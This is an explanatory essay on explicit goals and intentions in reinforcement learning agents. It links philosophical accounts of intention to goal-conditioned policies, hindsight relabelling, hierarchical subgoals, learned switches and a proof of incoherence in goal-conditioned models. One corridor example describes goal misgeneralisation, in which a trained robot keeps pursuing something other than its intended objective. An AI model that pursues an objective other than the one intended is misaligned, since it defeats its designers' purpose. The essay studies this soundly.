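# Explicit goals and intentions in reinforcement learning agents, and whether they make decisions more coherent

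## Goals, intentions and coherence in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm shifts the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward. In the standard form, the agent has no explicit statement of what it is supposed to achieve. Goal-conditioned agents, by contrast, receive or produce an explicit representation of a goal and use it to choose their actions.

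We would naturally expect an agent with explicit goals and intentions to behave more coherently, for instance by finishing what it starts and making the same choice each time it faces the same two options. Whether it does depends a good deal on how we define a goal, an intention and coherence, and people in machine learning, philosophy and law define these terms differently.

### A robot in a corridor

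In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a door at square 1 and a charger at square 5. The *state* is the square the robot stands on, and its possible *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *reward* is 1 for arriving at the charger, which ends the attempt, and 0 for any other step.

The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. If the next steps bring rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always stepping right, squares 4, 3, 2 and 1 have the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

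The finished policy need not refer to the charger, since it consists only of "step right" for each square. As Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a traditional agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the reward function itself. If the owner now wants the robot at the door, this policy is useless and training has to start again with a different reward.

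A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an input alongside the state. The robot on square 3 steps right if g is the charger and left if g is the door. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code, which the policy takes as input, paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress and supplies the reward during training. In the corridor, the code could be the number 1 or 5, and the function could give a reward when the robot's square matches it.

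The formal step is small, since two ordinary policies labelled "door" and "charger", plus a rule that selects the one matching the goal, already satisfy the definition. A single network trained on many goals adds something more, because what it learns about one goal can help with others, including new ones. But nothing in π(a | s, g) keeps g fixed. If the robot is given "charger" and "door" on alternate steps, it will move back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever while following its policy perfectly.

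### Desires and intentions

Philosophers have studied this gap between having a goal and holding on to it in people. Donald Davidson's early work made prominent the view that acting intentionally means acting from one's desires and beliefs, and that an intention is nothing more than these. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) argued instead that people are planning creatures who settle on things in advance, sometimes between options that their desires and beliefs leave exactly tied. He could rationally desire both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he could not do both, but it would be a mistake to *intend* both. Intentions exist largely to coordinate what a person does over time, so they have to fit together into a plan that she could carry out if her beliefs are true.

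*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans that guide further reasoning. Unlike a desire, an intention settles a question and narrows the ones that follow. Someone who merely wants to go to Paris tomorrow still has to weigh that against an invitation to London. Once she intends to go to Paris, she stops considering London and works out which train to take. She can reconsider, but she may have to rework the plans she has since built on that intention. Settling the question saves effort, which matters to any agent with limited time to think.

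Some philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, think that to intend something is to be already in the process of doing it, rather than to be in a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a difficult case for this view, in which a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. His walk can no longer be the shortest one, and it is hard to say what still directs his steps toward that outcome except the intention in his mind. An intent representation is an internal state that encodes what an agent is trying to bring about and on which its actions depend. Anyone who searches a neural network for one is in effect treating intention as a state of mind.

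Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, then defined commitment exactly, by setting out the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. An agent has a *persistent goal* p if it believes p is now false, has the goal that p become true, and keeps that goal until it believes either that p holds or that p never will. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to believe it is about to do the action and then do it. The web page *Cohen and Levesque* (1994) lists seven properties that the two researchers wanted such a definition to capture, including that agents try again after a failed attempt and need not intend every side effect they expect.

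Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) note in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* that the definition leaves unanalysed the other reasons an agent might give up a goal, and that one textbook calls the approach "the road to hell". Later logics mostly treated intention as a basic notion instead of defining it in terms of goals.

Researchers carried the distinction over to software fairly directly. In 1988, Bratman and colleagues sketched a design that became the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program keeps track of what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described three strategies for such a program in 1991. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, a single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up when the intended outcome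 is no longer among its goals. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate why the details matter with a household robot called Bobby. The first version drops each errand when the next request arrives, so it never delivers the beer people asked for. The second puts everything off until the last moment and reaches the shop after closing time. The third schedules its tasks but cannot reschedule them, so a long cleaning job leaves no time for the dinner shopping. Much later work concerns how to revise intentions sensibly. Leask's *GROVE*, for example, models agents that keep their intentions consistent with their beliefs and with one another while also considering the quality of the resulting plan.

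In programs of this kind, a human writes each intention as an entry in a data structure. A neural network trained on rewards has no such entries, so researchers have to investigate whether it has intentions.

### Given, generated and ascribed goals

"The agent's goal" can mean at least three things. Someone may *give* the agent a goal as an input, as the owner does in the corridor. The agent may *generate* the goal itself. Colas and colleagues call agents "autotelic" if they set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Or an observer may *ascribe* a goal to the agent based on its behavior, without claiming anything about what is inside it.

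Whether an agent is given its goals or generates them depends on what one counts as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues discuss Agent57, a game-playing system that selects, at the start of each episode, a number that sets the balance between two kinds of reward. Its designers never mentioned goals. But if one treats that number as a goal code and counts the selecting mechanism as part of the agent, then Agent57, with its code unchanged, sets its own goals.

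Ascribed goals need more care, because almost any behaviour looks aimed at something. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes the intention quotient, which measures how close an agent's policy comes to the best possible policy for reaching some outcome. As a safeguard, the paper also measures the scope of agency, which is the gap between what the best and worst policies could have achieved. If the corridor floor were a conveyor belt that carried the robot to square 5 whatever it did, the gap would be zero, and the robot's arrival would not be evidence that it aimed to get there. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses both measures to judge, after an accident, whether an autonomous system was acting so as to cause it.

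Even a high score does not establish an intention in Bratman's sense. In one of his examples, a skilled player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. An observer who scored the player's aim would ascribe both goals, but the player cannot rationally *intend* to hit both targets.

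### Can an agent without a model intend anything?

Some agents have or learn a model of how their actions change the world, and use it to plan ahead. Model-free agents instead learn by trial and error, which makes rewarded actions more probable, and after training they just look up an action for the current state in their policy. The corridor robot is model-free, which raises the question of whether it intends to reach the charger.

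Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such an agent can have intentions. They start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that the action might bring X about, and acts because of that belief. For the agent, reward for X can stand in for wanting it. Training made "step right" more probable because it led to the charger more often than "step left" did, and this can stand in for the belief and for acting on it. The definition doesn't require planning. They also point to habits, which we count as intentional even though people carry them out without deliberating.

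Ashton and Franklin concede that belief is the weak point. An agent with no model cannot predict what its step will bring about, so it is hard to say that it has a belief about X. They turn instead to another of Duff's tests, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. They suggest that a value function might support a similar test based on disappointment. For example, the robot on square 3 might expect 0.9 and get nothing. This is ingenious, but a policy can run without its value function after training, and the agent then has no expected value to compare with the result. The comparison with habit is also weaker than it looks. On the account they borrow from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, a habitual action is intentional because the person consciously formed the relevant intention at some point. The robot has received rewards but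 has never consciously formed an intention. Ashton and Franklin eventually allow that model-free agents may count as intentional only in conjunction with the environment that trained them, which is a much weaker claim than that the agent itself has an intention.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) makes the more modest claim that model-free methods do not explicitly plan more than a step ahead but "implicitly make plans", because expected reward carries information back from future states. The 0.81 on square 2, for example, reflects a charger three steps away.

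What seems to me to decide the matter is that "model-free" describes a training method and leaves open what ends up inside the network.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites a study by Wijmans and colleagues that found map-like structures inside navigation agents, although their training supplied no explicit model. A lookup table for five squares cannot contain an intention in Bratman's sense, since nothing in it settles a question or constrains a later choice. A large network with memory, trained by the same kind of algorithm, might contain one, but only examining the network would show whether it does.

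### What would show that an intent representation is real

An investigator should be able to read the agent's goal from its internal state. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) is an early example, though it concerns other agents' goals. Three agents had to cover three landmarks between them, and one agent's hidden layers contained information about where the others were heading from the start of an episode.

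Being able to read the goal out of the network's state is not enough, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Changing the state must also change the behaviour. If "charger" is overwritten with "door" while the robot stands on square 3, it should turn left. The state must also last. If the owner shows the goal once and then removes it, a robot with a lasting intent representation, unlike one that only reacts to what is in front of it, still heads for the right end of the corridor several steps later.

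An ordinary goal-conditioned policy meets the first two conditions almost automatically, since its designers built the goal input to be legible and to steer the actions. The policy alone does not make a goal last. Colas and colleagues borrow a definition from psychology in which a goal is something the organism is *committed* to approach or avoid. In their standard algorithm, however, the commitment comes from the loop that draws a goal at the start of an attempt and keeps it until the end. The policy itself would follow a new goal at every step if given one.

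### Three senses of coherence

*Dynamic consistency* means that an agent's present choice fits the choices it will make later. Suppose the robot can stop for a reward of 5 or go one step further for a reward of 8, and it values a reward r that is d steps away at r/(1 + d). Three steps before the smaller reward, it values that reward at 5/4 = 1.25 and the larger one at 8/5 = 1.6, so it plans to go past. When it reaches the smaller reward, the values are 5 and 8/2 = 4, so it stops. Its choices at each moment fit a single set of scores, but the scores at one moment conflict with those at another.

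An agent can avoid this by foreseeing the lapse and planning around it, or by sticking to the plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* observes that sticking to a plan requires some form of memory. A policy whose only input is the current square has no access to an earlier plan unless someone adds the plan to the state.

*Preference consistency* means that an agent's choices among outcomes fit a single ranking or set of scores. A robot that picks the charger over the door, the door over the window and the window over the charger lacks it, because no ranking can include all three preferences. The robot could still have *goal persistence*, which means pursuing the same goal over time, despite setbacks and distractions, if it always drove to the place it picked without turning aside.

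An agent can also drop its goal while its choices remain coherent. For example, a robot heading to a charger worth 1 might turn round when somebody leaves a parcel worth 5 by the door. It has dropped its goal, but its choices fit one set of scores throughout. Most people would say it was right to turn round, so more persistence does not always mean better decisions.

These properties are different from success at the task, since a robot can lack one of them and still succeed. The robot that stops for the smaller reward may reach the charger before its battery runs out, the one with circular preferences does fine when there is only one place to go, and the one that wanders off twice may arrive in time. Each robot can also be pursuing what its designer wanted, even if it does so rather badly.

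The original robot was trained only with the charger at square 5. If the charger is moved to square 1, the robot still steps right, reaches the end wall and keeps pushing. It is coherent in all three senses, because its earlier choices fit its later ones, its behaviour fits a single ranking in which squares further right are better, and it continues despite setbacks. But it never reaches the charger, and it is pursuing something other than the intended objective. This is similar to what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, but simpler.

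## How a goal or intent is built into an agent

Nobody can tell the robot at the end wall that its charger has moved, because its policy takes only the current square as input. Researchers build goals into agents in several ways, which differ in how much the agent does for itself. In the simplest designs, a person or a training program supplies the goal and the agent only pursues it. In the most autonomous ones, the agent picks its own subgoals and a learned switch determines when each one ends.

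### The goal as an extra input

The oldest approach adds the goal as a second input to the policy and the value function. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling studied agents that learn to reach many goals. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) presented a general method for learning values across states and goals. A universal value function, V(s, g; θ), estimates the value of every combination of state s and goal g, using adjustable weights θ.

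In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the value of being d steps from the goal is 0.9^(d−1). At square 2, this is 0.81 if the goal is the charger at square 5 and 1 if the goal is the door at square 1. A robot that knows where each step leads can use these values to choose an action. If its goal is the door, a step left from square 2 gives a reward of 1 immediately. A step right gives no reward and leads to square 3, which has the value 0.9, so the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot therefore goes left. When the owner changes g to the charger, the same function gives different values and the robot turns round without retraining.

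A table could do all this for five squares, but a learned function also estimates values for goals that never came up in training. The observed values form a grid with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Schaul and colleagues factored this grid into one vector per state and one per goal, then trained a model to produce the vectors directly from s and g. The model can also produce a vector for a new goal, and they showed that the method could generalise to unseen goals. A robot that has practised reaching squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 might then have a sensible estimate for square 3.

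Colas and colleagues treat a goal g as a set of constraints on the states the agent should bring about. The constraints can be strict, such as an image of the desired scene or a target position in a maze, or loose, such as the instruction "find a red object or a wooden one". Whatever the goal's form, methods usually append the goal code to the state and feed both through an ordinary network. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, found that every goal-representation method they knew of does this.

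### Relabelling a failed attempt

Goal inputs create a practical problem when the only reward comes from reaching the goal. An untrained robot that never reaches it receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by rewriting the goal after the attempt.

Suppose the robot starts on square 3 and has three steps to reach its goal, the charger on square 5. It steps right, left and left again, ending on square 2. The training program stores these three transitions. It then copies them, changes the goal in the copy to square 2, where the robot ended up, and recomputes the copy's rewards.

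| Step | Movement | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 → 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 → 2 | 0 | 1 |

Before relabelling, no transition gives a reward. Afterwards the third one does, and the value function can spread that reward back to earlier moves. For goal 2, a step left from square 3 is now worth 1, and a step left from square 4 is worth 0.9. The robot's first move, from 3 to 4, is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent can therefore learn from a single failure how to reach square 2 and that its first step was a detour.

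The program can also use squares other than the final one as new goals. The general rule in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) is to replace a transition's goal with a state visited later in the same episode. If the square a step arrives on counts as a later state, step 1 could have square 4, 3 or 2 as its new goal, step 2 could have 3 or 2, and step 3 could only have 2. Three of these six relabelled transitions earn a reward: step 1 with goal 4, step 2 with goal 3 and step 3 with goal 2.

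Relabelling works because the corridor behaves the same whatever goal the robot is trying to reach. Only the reward depends on the goal, so the program needs a function that can check whether any given goal has been achieved. The learning algorithm must also be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, or here by the same policy with a different goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide, or pick up and place objects, with a reward only for completing the task. When they removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that hindsight relabelling was crucial for training. The policies also worked on a physical robot.

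The robot can learn from the relabelled goal, but that goal did not guide its actions. The robot chose all three steps with the charger, not "square 2", as its input. Someone who read the relabelled records to find out what the robot had been trying to do would get the wrong answer.

### Describing a goal by how to reach it

Coordinates can be a misleading description of a goal. Suppose a maze has six squares, with A, B and C in a row above D, E and F. A wall separates the rows except at the right-hand end, where C opens onto F. Squares A and D touch, but the only route between them is A–B–C–F–E–D, which takes five steps. A robot at B must therefore go left to reach A but right to reach D, so a policy that receives coordinates has to learn that two almost identical goals require opposite directions.

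Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, instead describe a goal by how far it is from everywhere else. They define the temporal distance as d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g), where V* is the best achievable value when the agent earns 1 for being at the goal. With γ = 0.9, for example, a value of 0.729 corresponds to a distance of 3. In a maze with no randomness, this distance is the number of steps on the shortest path. If we list the distances from A, B, C, D, E and F in that order, goal A becomes [0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 3] and goal D becomes [5, 4, 3, 0, 1, 2], so the two neighbours now have very different representations.

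A large maze has too many squares for a complete list, so one can measure the distance from a limited number of landmarks a₁, …, a_K:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

With C and E as the landmarks, square A is two steps from C and four from E, which gives φ(A) = [2, 4]. Square D is three steps from C and one from E, so φ(D) = [3, 1].

The agent can use such a code to estimate its distance to a goal by finding the length of the route through each landmark and taking the shortest. Sakib and colleagues write this as min over i of [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)]. For a robot on F heading to A, the route through C takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps and the one through E takes 1 + 4 = 5, so the estimate is 3, which is correct. For a robot on B, the estimate is also 3, even though A is right next to it, because neither landmark lies between the two. More landmarks make such errors rarer. Sakib and colleagues used 64 in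 their simplest mazes and 256 in those with a walking robot.

Park and colleagues proved that the full list contains enough information for an optimal policy. A short list may not. If C were the only landmark, for example, B and F would have the same code, [1]. They also proved, under some technical assumptions, that irrelevant noise doesn't affect the full list. Two photographs of the same scene in different light would count as the same goal, because the number of steps to reach the scene doesn't depend on the light.

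The true distances are unknown in most realistic settings, so Park and colleagues learn an approximation from recorded behaviour. They train a value function of the form ψ(s)ᵀφ(g), which multiplies a vector for the state by a vector for the goal. They keep φ(g) as the goal code and train a separate policy that takes it as input, because identifying a goal and reaching it can require different information. In a maze, a four-legged robot's position is enough to describe the goal, but moving the robot also requires knowing its joint angles.

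The learned code raised the average success rate on 13 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks from 34% to 41% with one of the learning algorithms tested. However, Sakib and colleagues later found no consistent benefit from exact distances in mazes.

*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) describes how a *contrastive* code is learned. The training program takes a state and an action from a recorded attempt and pairs them with two candidate goals: a later state from the same attempt and a random state from the whole dataset. One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns the candidate goal into a vector ψ(g). Training makes the product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) large for the later state and small for the random one. If training succeeds completely, the exponential of the product is proportional to p(g | s, a)/p(g), which measures how much more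 often g follows this action in this state than it occurs overall. For example, if square 5 makes up 20% of all recorded squares but 40% of those that follow a step right from square 3, with nearer futures counting for more, the ratio is 2. The policy then learns to choose actions that make the product large. The ratio depends on how the recorded agents behaved, whereas the dual code is meant to reflect the shortest possible route.

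Neither kind of code affects how long the agent keeps its goal. Korniak and colleagues did make the agent commit to its actions for longer. Their policy outputs a chunk of several actions, usually three, and the agent carries them all out before choosing again. Across 11 simulated walking and navigation environments, this raised the success rate by an average of 93.1% relative to choosing one action at a time. Korniak and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better goal codes rather than to commitment, because three successive actions carry more information than one about where an agent is going. The drawback is that the agent ignores whatever it observes until the chunk ends.

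### Subgoals from a higher level

A hierarchical agent generates some of its own goals. Its high-level policy chooses a subgoal every k steps, and its low-level policy takes that subgoal as input and chooses the individual actions. The low level receives reward for reaching the subgoal, while the high level receives the environment's reward from those k steps.

In a longer corridor of 21 squares, the robot starts on square 1, the charger is on square 21 and k = 5. The high level first outputs square 6, and the low level steps right five times. The high level then outputs 11, 16 and finally 21. It has made four choices instead of 20, so it is much easier to work out which choice was responsible for the reward. Choosing subgoals also makes exploration more efficient. If the robot takes 20 random steps, most of them cancel out and it typically ends up only a few squares from where it started,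 whereas picking a random subgoal and heading for it covers more of the corridor.

A counter, rather than either network, holds the subgoal fixed. At steps 0, 5, 10 and so on, the program calls the high-level policy and stores the subgoal it outputs in a variable. At the steps in between, the program reads the stored subgoal and passes it to the low-level policy.

The robot can get stuck when it can't reach its subgoal. Suppose a gate between squares 8 and 9 closes while the robot is on square 6, with 11 as its subgoal. The robot reaches square 8 in two steps and spends the other three pushing against the gate. If the high level always picks the square five ahead, it then outputs 13, and the robot pushes for another five steps. The high level now receives square 8 as input again, and if it has no memory or randomness, it must output 13 again. The robot keeps pushing against the gate until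 the attempt runs out of time.

The high level could break the loop by picking subgoals with some randomness, remembering which ones have failed, or learning from further training that 13 is a poor choice when the gate is closed, provided its input includes the gate. Hindsight relabelling can help with this training by replacing subgoal 11 in the record with square 8, which the low level reached. But none of these changes makes the agent give up as soon as success becomes impossible. The counter also keeps a subgoal in force after the robot has reached it, unless the designer adds a rule to stop early. The counter fits none of Rao and Georgeff's three commitment strategies, because it drops a subgoal after k steps regardless of whether the agent has succeeded, could still succeed or has any further use for it.

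*Options* are a more flexible alternative to the counter. An option is a reusable subroutine that runs for several steps and has its own stopping condition. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the idea in 1999. Good options are hard to learn. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing methods for learning them by trial and error often end in degenerate solutions. For example, an option may stop after a single step, which provides no persistence, or never stop, which leaves the higher level with nothing to decide.

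### Subgoals that nobody labelled

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google started with a network that had no goal input. They trained it much like a language model, to predict the next item in a sequence, except that the sequences recorded what expert agents had observed and done. The records contained no rewards and no labels for the experts' goals.

One of the two environments was a 7-by-7 grid with four wall cells and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. A task was a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the attempt. The colours came in fixed pairs (0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7), and each pair counted as one subgoal. The experts performed 16 tasks of three pairs each, such as 0-1-4-5-2-3. The test task had six pairs, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, and none of its five changes from one pair to the next occurred in the experts' tasks. The other environment was similar,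 but a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to walk between four coloured areas while the network set the forces on its eight joints. Here each colour was a subgoal, and the test again required a new, longer sequence.

Kobayashi and colleagues first tested whether the network had learned the subgoals. They looked for them in its *residual stream*, a running vector that each layer of the network reads and adds to. In the grid environment, they trained simple linear classifiers, or *probes*, to predict the expert's current subgoal from this vector. Accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common pairs. Accuracy was limited partly because nobody could know the subgoal at the beginning of a walk, when the first steps towards red may also be the first steps towards green. The probes assigned more probability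 to the correct subgoal as the expert took more steps.

They then tested whether they could use these internal states to steer the network. For each subgoal they trained a separate *controller*, a matrix U that changes the residual stream e to e + Ue, and left the rest of the network unchanged. At this stage they used the true subgoal labels both to train the controllers and to decide when to activate each one. By activating the controllers in the right order, they got the network to complete the test tasks with a high success rate. This worked best with controllers in the middle of the network, although the probes could detect the subgoal just as well in later layers. An investigator might therefore find a goal in one layer but have to change it in another. The experiment shows that a small change inside the network is enough to direct it towards a subgoal. It doesn't prove that the original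 network used the information the probes found, because the controllers were themselves trained to reach each subgoal.

### A learned switch

In the main experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues took away the labels. They froze the first network and trained a second one, the *metacontroller*, to find the subgoals and work out when each one began and ended. At every step, the metacontroller does three things:

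1. An encoder reads the residual stream and proposes a new code z̃ₜ, which consists of eight numbers.
2. A switching unit outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1, and the code in force becomes zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.
3. A decoder turns zₜ into a controller, which changes the residual stream as before.

If β is 1, the new code replaces the old one, and if β is 0, the old code stays unchanged. Values in between make the code drift gradually. With β = 0.02 at every step, only 36% of the original code would remain after 50 steps, so a lasting subgoal requires a β very close to zero.

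The trained switch behaved almost exactly like this, staying near 0 for long stretches and jumping to about 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the resulting division into subgoals as essentially perfect. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions of the experts' actions and penalized the amount of information in the codes. It didn't directly reward infrequent switching, but the penalty made it better to send one code per subgoal and keep it until the next subgoal began.

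During this training, the encoder receives the entire recorded attempt, including later steps, because the expert's destination is often unclear at first. The switching unit receives only the past, so it can also work in a live attempt. Freezing the first network was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very beginning, which is one of the degenerate solutions that also occur when agents learn options.

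Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the codes stood for particular destinations. They let the ant wander with random codes and saved the ones that were active when it reached each colour. They then inserted a saved code at step 30 of an attempt in a different layout, sometimes when the ant was already on its way to another colour. The ant reached the chosen colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the intervention. In a harder version, they used a code to send the ant to colour 1 straight after colour 0, an order that never occurred in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly influence where the ant goes, but the interventions failed in most attempts, so it is a little generous to call the codes "a compact, steering-capable representation of functional intent", as the paper does. The saved codes came from noisy random behaviour in other layouts, which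 may partly explain the failures.

Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence. Even after training on the experts' behaviour, the first network completed the sequence only about once in a million attempts when it sampled actions from its own predictions. They therefore trained a new policy to choose the codes in place of the encoder. They rounded β to 0 or 1, so each code stayed in force until the switch fired. In the grid, the policy could then solve the test with as few as six choices.

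This method, which they call *internal RL*, reached a high success rate in both environments. They present the result as learning curves without stating a final figure, and they scale the ant's curve to the experts, which completed the test task only 70% of the time. All four alternatives failed to learn within a million attempts:

- reinforcement learning on the first network's individual actions
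- CompILE, an earlier method for finding subroutines in unlabelled demonstrations
- internal RL with two networks trained together from the start
- internal RL with a new code at every step

The last comparison is the most informative about persistence, because the version tested differs from the full method only in not keeping a code in force. This version also succeeded relatively often at the start, but it could not build on its successes. To explain this, Kobayashi and colleagues argue mathematically that when the policy makes one choice per subgoal, the noise in its learning signal does not grow with the number of steps, which makes it much easier to identify the choice that earned the reward. The comparison is good evidence that keeping a subgoal in force helps an agent learn a long task, but the experiment did not measure whether the agent's choices also became more coherent. The tasks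 were also small and had a clear structure of subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage.

### What ends a goal

The constructions differ most in what keeps a goal in force and what removes it.

| Construction | Where the goal sits | What sets it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal as an extra input | Input to the policy and value function | A user or the training program | Usually one attempt | Reaching the goal, or the time limit |
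| Hindsight relabelling | Stored records of past attempts | The training program, afterwards | It never guides an action | Does not apply |
| Dual or contrastive code | The same input, as a learned or computed vector | A user or the training program | Usually one attempt | Reaching the goal, or the time limit |
| Subgoal every k steps | A variable between two policies | The high-level policy | k steps | A counter |
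| Metacontroller with internal RL | A code that changes the middle of a network | A policy trained on reward | Varies | A learned switch, or the end of the attempt |

Only the last of these designs has a rule for commitment other than a fixed interval or the end of the attempt. In Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. Many training programs cover the first condition by ending the attempt when the agent reaches its goal, but none of the designs covers the second. Even the metacontroller's switch learned when to fire from nearly optimal experts, which moved on because they had reached a subgoal and rarely turned back from one. It had few examples of giving up, so there is little reason to expect it to fire just because a gate has closed.

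A universal value function could supply the missing rule if the agent dropped g whenever V(s, g) fell close to zero, but the agent might then also drop goals that are only distant. With γ = 0.9, a goal 50 steps away has a value of about 0.006, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a learned estimate. Hindsight relabelling may make the estimate worse, because the agent went on to reach every relabelled goal. An agent that learned mostly from such records would have seen very few impossible goals.

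## What mathematical analysis shows about coherence

An agent's best next step often depends on what it will do afterwards, which its goal alone does not determine. This problem is easiest to see when a designer trains a network on recorded attempts instead of through trial and error. The network learns to predict what happens in those attempts, and the designer then uses it to predict which action would come next in a successful one. Decision Transformer works roughly this way, choosing actions by conditioning on a high return. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) proves that such a policy can make choices that conflict with its own later ones, even if every prediction is exact.

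### The mountain race

In their example, a runner in a race first chooses between a ridge and a forest, then between an upper and a lower branch. On the ridge, the upper branch leads quickly to the finish and the lower one ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead slowly to the finish. A fast finish always counts as success, a slow one counts with probability 3/4, and a fall never counts. The recorded runners chose at random at every fork.

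Of 1,000 such runners, 500 take the ridge and 250 of them succeed. The other 500 take the forest and 375 of them succeed. The overall success rate is therefore 0.625. Of the 625 who succeed, 40% took the ridge and 60% took the forest. A policy that conditions on success copies these proportions, so it takes the ridge with probability 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6.

The policy conditions on success again at the second fork. Every successful ridge runner took the upper branch, so the policy always takes it. The forest branches are equally good, so the policy still chooses between them at random. Its success rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85.

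This is a big improvement, but the first choice makes no sense given the second. The policy favours the forest because half of the recorded runners who took the ridge fell, although it would never fall there itself. It chooses the first trail as if it would then behave like those runners, when it should take its own later behaviour into account. The policy therefore lacks dynamic consistency. More data would not help, since 0.4 and 0.6 are already the exact conditional probabilities. A clearer goal would not help either, since the policy has the same goal, success, at both forks.

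### Measuring the mismatch

To measure incoherence, Karwowski and Douglas compare the policy with a second one derived from the policy's own prospects. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability that the agent succeeds if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The comparison policy is

π^δ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/δ),

where the temperature δ controls how strongly it favours the better action. With δ = 1, each action's probability is proportional to its chance of success. For the conditioned runner, these chances are 1 on the ridge and 0.75 in the forest, so the comparison policy takes the ridge with probability 1/1.75 = 4/7, or about 0.57. With δ = 0.5 the chances are squared, and the figure rises to 0.64.

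The incoherence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is added up over the steps of an attempt, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it:

κ(π) = Σₜ E[ Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ln( π(a | sₜ) / π^δ(a | sₜ) ) ].

For the conditioned runner, the first fork contributes 0.4 ln(0.4/0.571) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.429) = 0.059. The second fork contributes zero because the two policies agree there. The original random runners have infinite incoherence because they sometimes step into the chasm and the comparison policy never does.

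### Retraining on its own actions

An obvious remedy is to run the new policy, record the results and condition on success again. Of 1,000 runners who follow the conditioned policy, 400 take the ridge and all succeed, while 600 take the forest, of whom 450 succeed. The ridge now accounts for 400 of the 850 successes, so its probability rises to 0.471. The success rate becomes 0.471 + 0.529 × 0.75 = 0.868. Further rounds give the following values.

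| Round | Probability of ridge | Success rate | Incoherence at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random runners) | 0.500 | 0.625 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.850 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.868 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.886 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.975 | 0.261 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.560 |

Each round multiplies an action's probability by its current chance of success, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. In the race, this multiplies the odds of choosing the ridge over the forest by 4/3 in every round after the first, so the probability of choosing the ridge doesn't pass 99% until round 19.

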